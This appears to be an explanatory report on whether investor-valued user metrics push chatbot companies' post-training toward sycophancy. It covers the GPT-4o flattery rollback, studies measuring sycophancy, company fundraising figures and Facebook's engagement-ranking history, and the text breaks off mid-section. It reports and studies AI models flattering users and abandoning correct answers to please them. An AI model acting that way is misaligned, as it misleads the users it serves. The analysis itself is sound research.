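# How investor-facing user metrics shape post-training choices about sycophancy and retention

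## User metrics, post-training and sycophancy

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The small group of users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew it within days and acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable".

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. One explanation for it is that chatbot companies raise money partly on how many people use their products and how often those people come back, and people may come back to a chatbot that flatters them. This explanation uses terms from both investing and machine learning, so it helps to define those terms first.

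### Counting users

Daily active users (DAU) are the accounts or devices that used a product at least once in a day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the same count over a week or a month. Longer periods include less frequent users, so someone who asks a chatbot one question and never returns is still a monthly active user for that month. OpenAI usually reports the weekly figure. In early 2026, in *Scaling AI for everyone*, it reported more than 900 million weekly active users and more than 50 million paying consumer subscribers.

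Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent or frequency of visits. A common measure of frequency is daily active users divided by monthly active users (DAU/MAU). If the ratio is 25%, the average monthly user uses the product about one day in four. In *Do You Have Lightning In a Bottle?*, a guide for founders, Bryan Kim (2023) calls 25% "OK" for a young social app and 50% "great". Kim led growth at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, before joining the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

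Retention is the share of a group of users who are still using the product after a given time, and churn is the share of active users who stop in a given period. To measure retention, a company follows a cohort, meaning everyone who signed up in the same day, week or month. Here is a cohort of 1,000 people at the rates Kim labels "OK":

| Days after sign-up | Still active | Share of cohort |
| --- | --- | --- |
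| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 500 | 50% |
| 7 | 350 | 35% |
| 30 | 200 | 20% |

The last row counts only people who open the app on the thirtieth day itself. A looser version counts anyone who came back at any point up to that day. Kim finds it less useful because a seven-day score of 50% could mean that half the cohort returned the next morning and nobody returned after that.

A product can grow quickly on numbers like these. Suppose 1,000 people sign up in January, 2,000 in February and 4,000 in March, and a fifth of each cohort stays permanently while the rest leave after their first month. Monthly active users go from 1,000 to 2,200 to 4,600. But only 600 of the 3,000 people who joined in January and February are still active in March, and if sign-ups stopped in April, the total would fall to 1,400. This is why Kim asks companies for retention by cohort rather than a single blended figure.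 Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), two colleagues at the same firm, compare spending on sales and marketing without strong retention to pouring water into a leaky bucket in *Retention Is All You Need*.

AI products seem to lose many customers early. Rodriguez and Immerman describe a surge of "AI tourists" who sign up, look around and leave within a couple of months. They propose measuring retention from month three, once the tourists have gone. If a company keeps 400 of 1,000 customers at month three and 360 at month twelve, its retention is 36% by the usual measure and 90% by theirs. An investor in AI companies has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but Rodriguez and Immerman do have a reason for using it, which is that the customers who remain may behave quite differently from those who left. They also point to ChatGPT's usage curve, which turns upward after the early losses as people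 come back or use it more.

Another investor, Tunguz (2026), wrote in *The AI Colander* that AI models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers at month five. Facebook and Instagram keep closer to 80%. Tunguz counts by model, and new models displace old ones every month or two, so some of the lost customers are probably moving to the next release. Even so, a chatbot company that wants to look like Facebook to its investors needs to keep more of its customers.

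### From pretrained model to release

A chatbot company can change the app around the model or the model's behaviour. It does most of the work on behaviour in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is probably the fullest public account of the order in which a large company does this work, though other companies may do it somewhat differently.

Post-training starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It can continue a document but has no consistent way of behaving as an assistant. The company first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of ideal responses written by people or by existing models.

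Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. When the scores reflect which responses people prefer, this is preference training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known kind. People can't rate every response a model writes in training, so companies often train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer and score the responses.

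OpenAI combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. How these signals are weighted matters as much as which ones are included. A signal that slightly favours agreeable answers may do no harm while a stronger signal for accuracy outweighs it, but may start to affect the model's answers when the balance shifts.

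OpenAI then evaluates the finished candidate, which often combines several changes that staff tested separately. It runs the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and other areas. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use before deciding whether to release the model.

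Users' reactions can influence a model at two points, as a reward signal during training and as evidence in the release decision. A reward signal pushes the model towards responses users approve of at every step of training, while an A/B test only helps choose among models that already exist. But a company could keep all user data out of training and still end up with a flattering model by repeatedly releasing whichever version people used most.

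### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' own interests. A warm answer that is also true and useful is not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) accordingly treats sycophancy as a boundary failure, which occurs when accommodating the user begins to compromise the answer's integrity. The term can mislead because, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025), it ordinarily means calculated insincerity for personal gain. A model can be sycophantic without that motive.

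In the plainest form of sycophancy, the model abandons a correct answer because the user states a wrong one or just asks "Are you sure?" The Model Spec forbids this. According to the passage reproduced in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Praising a weak poem or business plan is different because there is no correct answer to check against, but the Spec covers that too. The assistant should give constructive criticism and not act as "a sponge that doles out praise".

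Sycophancy can also mean validating a person's conduct or self-image, as when someone describes a fight with a partner and the model tells them they did nothing wrong. Cheng (2025) argues that this carries risks that sycophancy on factual questions doesn't, because people often ask for advice to get an outside view. Unearned affirmation can reinforce harmful beliefs and leave people feeling entitled to act on a one-sided reading of events.

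A model can show one form and hardly any of another. The experimenters behind *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) put opposite opinions to a model, 20 times each, and counted how often it agreed. It agreed with 100% of the statements on one side of cats versus dogs and 95% on the other. On the shape of the Earth and on evolution it agreed with one side every time and with the other never. A test built only on hard facts would have given this model a clean bill of health. (A test built only on pets would have condemned it for something that costs the user nothing.)

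Sycophancy also varies by subject in real conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an automatic classifier to assess conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

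### The dispute over measurement

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that these numbers share no agreed definition of sycophancy, so results are hard to compare. A study of "sycophancy" may have measured whether a model agrees with false claims, endorses people's behaviour in personal conflicts, supports their politics, or fails to question how they framed a problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists published examples of each.

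Choosing who judges sycophancy is also a problem. Batzner and colleagues reviewed five common ways of testing for it and found that none asked how people perceive the responses, even though sycophancy involves trying to win people's favour. They suggest calling what such tests measure "agreeableness bias". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) introduced a scale for both human and automated raters. Raters associated its excitement component with good qualities in a model, but not its obsequiousness component. In tests of AI tutors for *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), automated judges disagreed in 14.1% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 9.3% for Claude 4.5, mostly where a response mixed empathy and hedging with correction.

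The most direct challenge came in September 2026 from Isley, Gaebler and colleagues. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, they separate substantive sycophancy, where the user's view changes the model's judgement, from social sycophancy, which consists of validation, praise and softened wording. They worry that tests for social sycophancy also pick up conversational receptiveness, a term from social psychology for language that shows a speaker has understood an opposing view, even while disagreeing with it. Earlier research links such language to more persuasion and less escalation of conflict.

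To check, they took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the top comment said yes. They scored the human comments and the answers of four models on four standard markers of social sycophancy. More receptive answers had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.64, although every answer compared told the poster they were in the wrong. They then had a model rewrite the human comments in more receptive language. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases but the sycophancy scores rose sharply, so telling people kindly that they were wrong in effect counted as more sycophantic than telling them harshly.

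In a further experiment, 200 people compared originals with rewrites. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Rewritten model answers gained only 0.13 points, perhaps because models already write receptively. This is decent evidence that the markers penalise tact, but weaker evidence that the tact helps. The participants reported preferences and expectations, and sycophancy is a problem because people like things that don't serve them.

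Isley and colleagues also offer a test that ignores tone. They present the same conflict once in the user's own voice and once as a neutral third-person account, and check whether the model shifts the blame. A score of 0.5 means no shift on balance, and a higher score means the model sides with the user. Three recent commercial models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older open-weight model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. When the researchers told two of the commercial models to be more receptive, their scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. When the models instead formed a judgement first and softened the wording afterwards, the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50, so a model can soften its tone without siding more with the user.

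Another advantage of the test is that it needs no human verdict to compare the model against. Many studies use popular online comments as that baseline, a practice Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned in a July 2026 letter to *Science* (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026). Results from the Isley experiment support this concern. Participants disagreed 27% of the time even when the top Reddit comment and a model both blamed the poster.

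### The links of the chain

The explanation that runs from investors to flattery has five links:

1. Investors value a number, such as weekly users or retention. Share-offering documents and investors' own writing can show this.
2. The company turns the number into a target. An investor's taste for retention doesn't establish that managers set goals for it, so this takes internal plans, memos or testimony.
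3. The target enters training or release decisions, through a reward signal or through the results of A/B tests.
4. The model becomes more agreeable as a result. Showing this means comparing models trained or selected in different ways, with a measure that can tell deference from tact.
5. Users return more often. A thumbs-up or a preference within one session isn't retention, so the evidence has to follow people over time.

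Each link between investor-facing metrics and post-training choices needs its own evidence. OpenAI's two statements on the April 2025 update are first-hand evidence that user feedback influenced both training and the decision to launch, but the company mentioned neither investors nor growth targets in them. Georgetown Law filled that gap by noting that AI companies have an incentive to make products people enjoy, and that agreeableness is one way to do it. This is a reasonable inference about motive, but it isn't direct evidence.

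The later links could also hold without the earlier ones. Meng's letter describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". If that is right, a laboratory with no investors could make a model sycophantic just by training it on which answers people liked.

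## User numbers in fundraising and share offerings

Companies make much of their case to investors in public, so whether investors value user numbers is the easiest link in the chain to check. How much they value them depends on the company. OpenAI has publicised its weekly users throughout its fundraising, and companion apps that carry advertising need a large audience. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and mostly reports revenue and large customers.

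### OpenAI's users and its valuation

Here are OpenAI's published counts of weekly users beside the share sales closest to them in time:

| Date of count | Weekly users | Nearest share sale | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | 500 million | $40 billion of new investment | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | $6.6 billion of shares sold by staff | $500 billion |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | $122 billion of new investment | $852 billion |
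| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | none | |

From the first row to the third, the number of weekly users rose by about 80% and the valuation nearly tripled. The valuation per weekly user rose from $600 in spring 2025 to about $950 a year later, so user growth alone can't explain the increase in valuation.

Revenue fits the valuations better than user numbers do. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported annualised revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The spring 2025 valuation was 50 times the 2024 figure, and the $852 billion valuation was at most 43 times the 2025 figure. Two data points aren't enough to establish what investors had in mind, but they suggest that users mattered largely as a source of revenue.

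Friar is responsible for OpenAI's finances, and her own account is similar. She reported that daily and weekly users were both at all-time highs and described a "flywheel" in which computing power produces better models, better models bring more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. She also wrote that as people form a habit of using AI, usage becomes more persistent, and that this predictability "strengthens the economics of the platform and supports long-term investment". This is close to a direct statement of the first link, and it concerns retention as well as the number of users.

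Friar argued that computing power limited OpenAI's growth, and she did not attribute that growth to an agreeable model. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025 and its revenue about tenfold, and she said more capacity would have brought in customers faster. Three annual figures are weak evidence for this, since a company that expects more customers also buys more computing power.

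The same essay helps explain why a missed user target would worry investors. OpenAI has to commit to computing power years ahead, even though its users can leave at any time. The company missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 the Wall Street Journal described unease among its investors. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said in June that OpenAI was reportedly missing internal revenue targets too. In January, Friar had conceded that growth "does not move in a perfectly smooth line" and written that OpenAI keeps its contracts flexible and commits capital in stages, as real demand appears. That may reassure a lender, but it also means that weak demand would hold back the next stage of spending.

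OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as weekly users if they sent a message in the past seven days. As a measure of depth, it also reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. That figure comes from a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, excluding people who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account. The note on the method doesn't specify whether people who later quit count as zeros, which makes a large difference to the average. Suppose half of a group send 10 messages a month and the other half send 30, for an average of 20. If the light users all leave and the average covers only those who remain, it rises by 50% to 30, even though the remaining users send no more messages than before.

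### The arithmetic of churn

A small change in churn has a large effect on the number of users a product can hold. Suppose a chatbot has U active users, gains N new ones a week and loses a share c of its users each week. The number of users the following week is

U × (1 − c) + N.

The number of users, U, stops changing when weekly losses, c × U, equal weekly gains, N, so U = N / c. With 10 million new users a week (N) and weekly churn of 2% (c), the chatbot settles at 500 million users. If churn falls to 1.9%, it settles at about 526 million.

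To get the same 26 million users from sign-ups alone, the company would need about 530,000 more every week, indefinitely. Even 10 million sign-ups a week is 520 million new people a year, and a product with a billion users will eventually run short of people who haven't tried it. As that happens, keeping existing users becomes more important.

The new level takes a long time to reach. The gap between the current total and the new one shrinks by only 1.9% a week:

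| Weeks after churn falls to 1.9% | Active users |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 500.0 million |
| 4 | 501.9 million |
| 26 | 510.3 million |
| 52 | 516.6 million |
| 104 | 522.7 million |

The total takes 36 weeks to complete half of its rise. An investor who checked it after a month would see an increase of 0.4% and might reasonably ignore it.

The company could find out much sooner than its investors. If it ran an A/B test with a million users in each group, about 20,000 people would leave the old model in one week and about 19,000 would leave the new one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 400, so a difference of 1,000 would stand out. The company can therefore choose between models based on a difference that its investors won't notice for months.

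These calculations assume that every user is equally likely to leave, but new users leave much faster than established ones, as the cohort figures in the previous section showed. They also treat leaving as permanent, though some people who disappear for a week are on holiday. Some who stay for a new model are only curious about it. A retention gap in the first week of a test may therefore not last long enough to amount to 26 million users.

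### What retention and traffic are worth to shareholders

Finance and marketing researchers have tried to put a value on retention. The usual starting point is the expected profit from one customer. If a customer brings in a margin m each year, stays from one year to the next with probability r, and the investor discounts future money at a rate i, the customer's future profits are worth

m × r / (1 + i − r).

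A customer's value is the sum of an endless series of yearly payments, each less likely to arrive than the last. With a margin of $100, retention of 90% and a discount rate of 12%, the customer is worth $409. Raising the margin by 1%, to $101, increases that value to $413. Raising retention by 1% instead, to 90.9%, increases it to $431, a gain of about 5%.

In *Valuing Customers*, Sunil Gupta, Donald Lehmann and Jennifer Stuart (2004) used published data on Amazon, Ameritrade, Capital One, eBay and E*Trade to estimate how many customers each would gain, how much it would earn from them and how long they would stay. A 1% improvement in retention raised a firm's estimated value by about 5%, compared with about 1% for the same improvement in margin and about 0.1% for the same improvement in the cost of acquiring customers. The estimates were reasonably close to market value for three of the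 companies, but not for Amazon or eBay.

Comparing a 1% improvement in retention with a 1% improvement in margin somewhat overstates the advantage of improving retention. Going from 90% to 90.9% sounds like a minor adjustment, but it means preventing one in eleven departures, which could easily cost more than improving margin by 1%. The result also comes from a valuation model, which estimates what retention ought to be worth but doesn't establish whether investors pay for it.

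In *The Eyeballs Have It* (2000), Brett Trueman, Franco Wong and Xiao-Jun Zhang compared the share prices of internet companies with their accounts and with two measures of traffic, the number of visitors and the number of pages viewed. Net income had no significant positive relation to price. Gross profit did, and each measure of traffic helped explain prices beyond what the accounts explained. Investors seemed to pay for an audience, at least when most of the companies were losing money and profits were a poor guide to their value.

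But those prices came from the boom of the late 1990s, and many of them collapsed soon afterwards. The study is good evidence about what investors were willing to pay for and poor evidence about what visitors eventually earned. For the link between investors and chatbots, the first is what matters: a company has a reason to chase a number if investors reward it, even if they are wrong to. (Facebook's share price has also reacted to its user numbers.)

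### MiniMax and the companion app

MiniMax is a Chinese AI company that published a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing in December 2025. It makes language and video models, and its most widely used product is a companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, where people talk to "emotionally responsive" virtual characters. The prospectus has unusually detailed figures for the app:

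| Talkie/Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly active users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| New users in the period | 10.4 million | 85.6 million | 51.0 million |
| Advertising revenue | none | $14.6 million | $11.2 million |
| Advertising as a share of all MiniMax revenue | none | 47.8% | 20.9% |

MiniMax counts app users as devices that performed at least one action in the month, and website users as accounts that logged in. It acknowledges that one person can have several accounts, so the number of people is probably lower than the number of users.

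The churn formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the app loses users. In the first nine months of 2025, the app gained about 5.7 million new users a month and averaged 20.1 million active users. If the number of active users had been constant, monthly churn would have been 28%. It was rising by roughly half a million a month, which lowers the estimate to about 26%. True churn could be higher, because returning users also replace some of those who leave. It could also be lower, because a user who stays with the app but buys a new phone is counted as one departure and one new user.

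Retention seems to have improved. In 2024 the app added about 7.1 million new users a month to sustain an average of 14.7 million active users. In 2025 it added fewer new users but had more active ones, so people must have stayed longer or come back more often.

MiniMax has a direct financial reason to want users to return often, because each visit is another chance to show them advertisements. It books advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, and it expects advertising to keep contributing revenue as its user base and engagement grow. Advertising brought in about 60% of the app's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Only about 1.4 million users paid for anything in that time, so advertising is the main way to earn money from everyone else.

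In its prospectus, MiniMax also presents users as a source of data as well as money, telling investors that its growing number of users provides "valuable feedback, enabling rapid product iteration and improvement". It doesn't specify whether it uses the feedback to train its models, change its apps or both.

User numbers can be a poor guide to income, even among MiniMax's own products. In the first nine months of 2025, its video generator, Hailuo AI, averaged 5.6 million monthly users and earned $17.5 million. Its companion app, Talkie/Xingye, had more than three times as many users and earned $18.8 million. That is about $3.10 per monthly user for Hailuo AI and 94 cents for Talkie/Xingye. Advertising's share of company revenue fell mainly because the video business grew, so the company became less dependent on engagement.

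### Grok inside SpaceX

SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, and with it the chatbot Grok and the social network X. In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX reported 550 million monthly users overall, of whom 117 million, or about 21%, used Grok's features.

These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's weekly ones, and trying a Grok feature while reading a social network is a weaker sign of attachment than opening a chatbot on purpose. The larger number may be most useful to investors as a measure of how many people SpaceX could still turn into Grok users, but they can't tell from it how many would stay.

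### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic has put less weight on the size of its audience for some time. When it raised $13 billion in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) cited annualised revenue of over $5 billion and more than 300,000 business customers. It also said the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, put the number above $100,000 at 11,900. Rijo (2026) also noted, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, that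 the filing shows no advertising business; the money comes from metered use and subscriptions.

This removes one reason to prolong conversations, but usage still matters. Metered use supplied 80% of first-half revenue, so Anthropic earns less straight away when metered customers send fewer requests. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, considered the durability of Anthropic's growth less clear than the growth itself. Its costs are much less flexible than its revenue. One equipment lease commits it to about $125 billion in rent over five years.

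Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, described buying the shares as a bet that customers will keep spending fast enough to cover such costs. She quoted the investor Tunguz, whose retention figures appeared earlier, as saying that one argument against a very high valuation is that customer loyalty is not guaranteed. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could hurt the company.

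Anthropic's third quarter showed how investors can respond to a change in usage. By late October 2026, Bloomberg had reported revenue of $16.8 billion, up about 45% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown by 144%. Anthropic's updated filing in November put third-quarter revenue at roughly $17 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Writing before that update, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated from prediction markets that the Bloomberg news took about 4% off the company's expected value. He thought the fall was small because investors already knew the likely reasons for the slowdown, which were that people had disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that usage dips in the third quarter anyway.

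If he is right about the cause, how much customers like a model affects Anthropic's revenue within months, even without advertising or a published user count. But these customers may like quite different things than consumers do. A programmer who pays by the request wants code that runs, and praise for a broken program won't help for long. Metered billing also gives Anthropic a reason to make answers longer than they need to be, but businesses check their bills, and Axios was already reporting corporate resistance to AI spending in June. The pressure towards flattery is therefore probably weaker at Anthropic than at a company that depends on consumer attention, though this is an inference from how Anthropic earns its money, and many people also talk to Claude about their private lives.

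### Safety as a cost to the business

If companies expect safer models to lose them users, they might admit it in a prospectus. Anthropic's filing comes close in its discussion of the US military. Anthropic had refused a condition allowing its models to be used for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

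Enforcing its rules could also cost Anthropic money. According to Fried, the company disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times and trains its own model on the answers.

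Both risks come from restricting who may use Claude and for what, not from how Claude treats its users, so they are only indirect evidence about sycophancy. OpenAI's content restrictions, which the company discussed with investors on a call in November 2025, are somewhat more relevant.

Anthropic has a legal reason to accept some of these costs. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the first page that it must balance investors' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. How much protection this gives is open to dispute. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety to look more like a normal company. If so, this is a small example of investors influencing what an AI company says about safety,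 though not necessarily what it does.

### What companies have to disclose about user numbers

A private company can largely choose which user numbers to publish and how to count them, as long as it doesn't mislead the people who buy its shares. A company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faces more specific expectations. SEC guidance that took effect in February 2020 covers the performance measures companies include in the part of a filing where managers explain their results. Its examples include daily and monthly active users.

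The SEC doesn't require every company to report user numbers. When a company does report them, the SEC expects it to define the measure and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it to run or monitor the business. The company should also disclose important assumptions behind the number. If it changes the method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and the effect on the number, so that investors don't mistake a new way of counting for growth.

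An explanation of how management uses the measure would be especially valuable. A user count in a press release shows that a company wants investors to see it. A statement that managers use the count to set goals or judge products would be evidence that the numbers given to investors also influence internal targets. But companies can answer in very general terms, and a sentence about "monitoring the business" wouldn't reveal whether anyone consults the count before releasing a model.

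OpenAI hasn't yet had to give such an explanation in public. It submitted its registration statement confidentially in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The filing was still confidential in late October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expected the share offering in 2027. A company that files this way must make the document public at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where it presents itself to investors (*Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). OpenAI's account of how its managers use the weekly user count, if it gives one, may therefore appear only a few weeks before the shares go on sale.

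## How social media companies turned user counts into ranking goals

The public knows much more about how Facebook's managers used their user counts than about how OpenAI's managers use theirs. Leaked documents and evidence from lawsuits connect the numbers Facebook gave investors with the goals it set its staff, the way it ranked posts and the changes it decided against. No AI company has exposed nearly as much of the chain. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. It also owns Instagram.)

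### Share prices and user numbers

In July 2018, Facebook reported 1.47 billion daily active users. Analysts had expected 1.48 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The count was flat in the United States and Canada and fell by 3 million in Europe, according to Fleishman's *Facebook's Stock Just Took a Massive Hit* (2018). The next day, Facebook's shares fell 19%. The $119.4 billion drop in its value was the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook's US$120B Thursday loss worst single-day wipeout in U.S. history* (2018).

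Revenue had also missed expectations, at $13.2 billion instead of $13.3 billion, so users and sales each fell short by less than 1%. DW's *Facebook shares dive 20 percent on growth fears* (2018) put more weight on a poor revenue outlook and rising costs. We can't tell from the share price alone how much each piece of bad news contributed to the drop.

The same problem arises with the fall in Meta's shares in February 2022. Facebook's daily users slipped from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion, the first decline in its history, and the shares lost 26%, or $237 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Shares Plunge As Facebook Reports First User Loss*. That is $237,000 for each lost user, far more than anyone thought a user was worth, so investors were probably reacting to what the decline implied about future growth. They also had other reasons to sell. TechCentral's *Meta shares plunge 20% as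 Facebook growth evaporates* (2022) mentions a weak forecast, privacy changes by Apple that made advertisements harder to target, and competition from TikTok.

Investors have also ignored bad usage figures. On 31 January 2018, Facebook said its changes had cut time spent on the site by 50 million hours a day. This was about 5%, according to SiliconANGLE (2018), or roughly two minutes per daily user. Daily users in the United States and Canada had also fallen for the first time. The shares rose 4% the next day. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* thought investors liked the large rise in revenue per advertisement. As with OpenAI, users seem to have mattered to investors mainly as a sign of future revenue.

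### Meaningful social interactions

By then Facebook was already changing how it ranked posts. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, from internal documents, that staff never worked out exactly why engagement was falling, though they suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts from friends. They feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In December 2017 the company quickly settled on a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI (Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*).

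In public, Facebook put more emphasis on well-being. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main page of posts, would favour posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with others. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Concern for well-being didn't necessarily conflict with the aim of keeping users. In an internal training video, an employee explained that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

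The system predicted which posts a user was likely to interact with and moved them up the feed. To measure success, Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. CNN Business saw an internal note with the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

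Hagey and Horwitz give somewhat different values for event replies. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words). Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A photograph that gets 100 likes from friends earns 100 points. A post that starts a quarrel between strangers and gets 20 one-sentence comments earns 180 points (20 comments × 30 points each × 0.3 for strangers). The points depended on a comment's length and who wrote it to whom, so an insult could earn as much as a message of condolence.

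The change worked on Facebook's own terms. According to Hagey and Horwitz, people spent less time on the platform in tests in August 2018, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more trustworthy and meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

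Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their content fail. Peretti had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Blaming an algorithm is a convenient way for a party to explain its own conduct, but researchers heard much the same in Spain, Taiwan and India.

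Emoji reactions were a smaller case of the same problem. From 2017 Facebook's ranking system treated every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five times as valuable as a like, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. An employee warned early on that this might favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to the extract in Machine Learning Times.

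### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Facebook staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI, which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests on civic and health information, reducing this boost also reduced false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

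Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. In an internal memo from April 2020, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is a second-hand account of Zuckerberg's view, but Stepanov wrote it at the time for people who had to act on it. Facebook had introduced MSI to improve the feed, but was now using it to decide which improvements could launch.

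In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that the company also eventually cut the value of the angry emoji to zero, with no effect on engagement. Facebook could learn this only by making the change.

Much of this is public because of Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021. Her disclosures went to the SEC, and her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, according to a report carried by Canal Meio. The documents are a selection, so they are better evidence that staff raised a warning than of how often managers listened. Haugen also said that Facebook tied employees' bonuses to MSI (ABC News, 2021). If she is right, employees had a financial reason to protect the metric.

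### The "bad for the world" experiment

Another leak came from inside Facebook in November 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described experiments in which the company first asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The company then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

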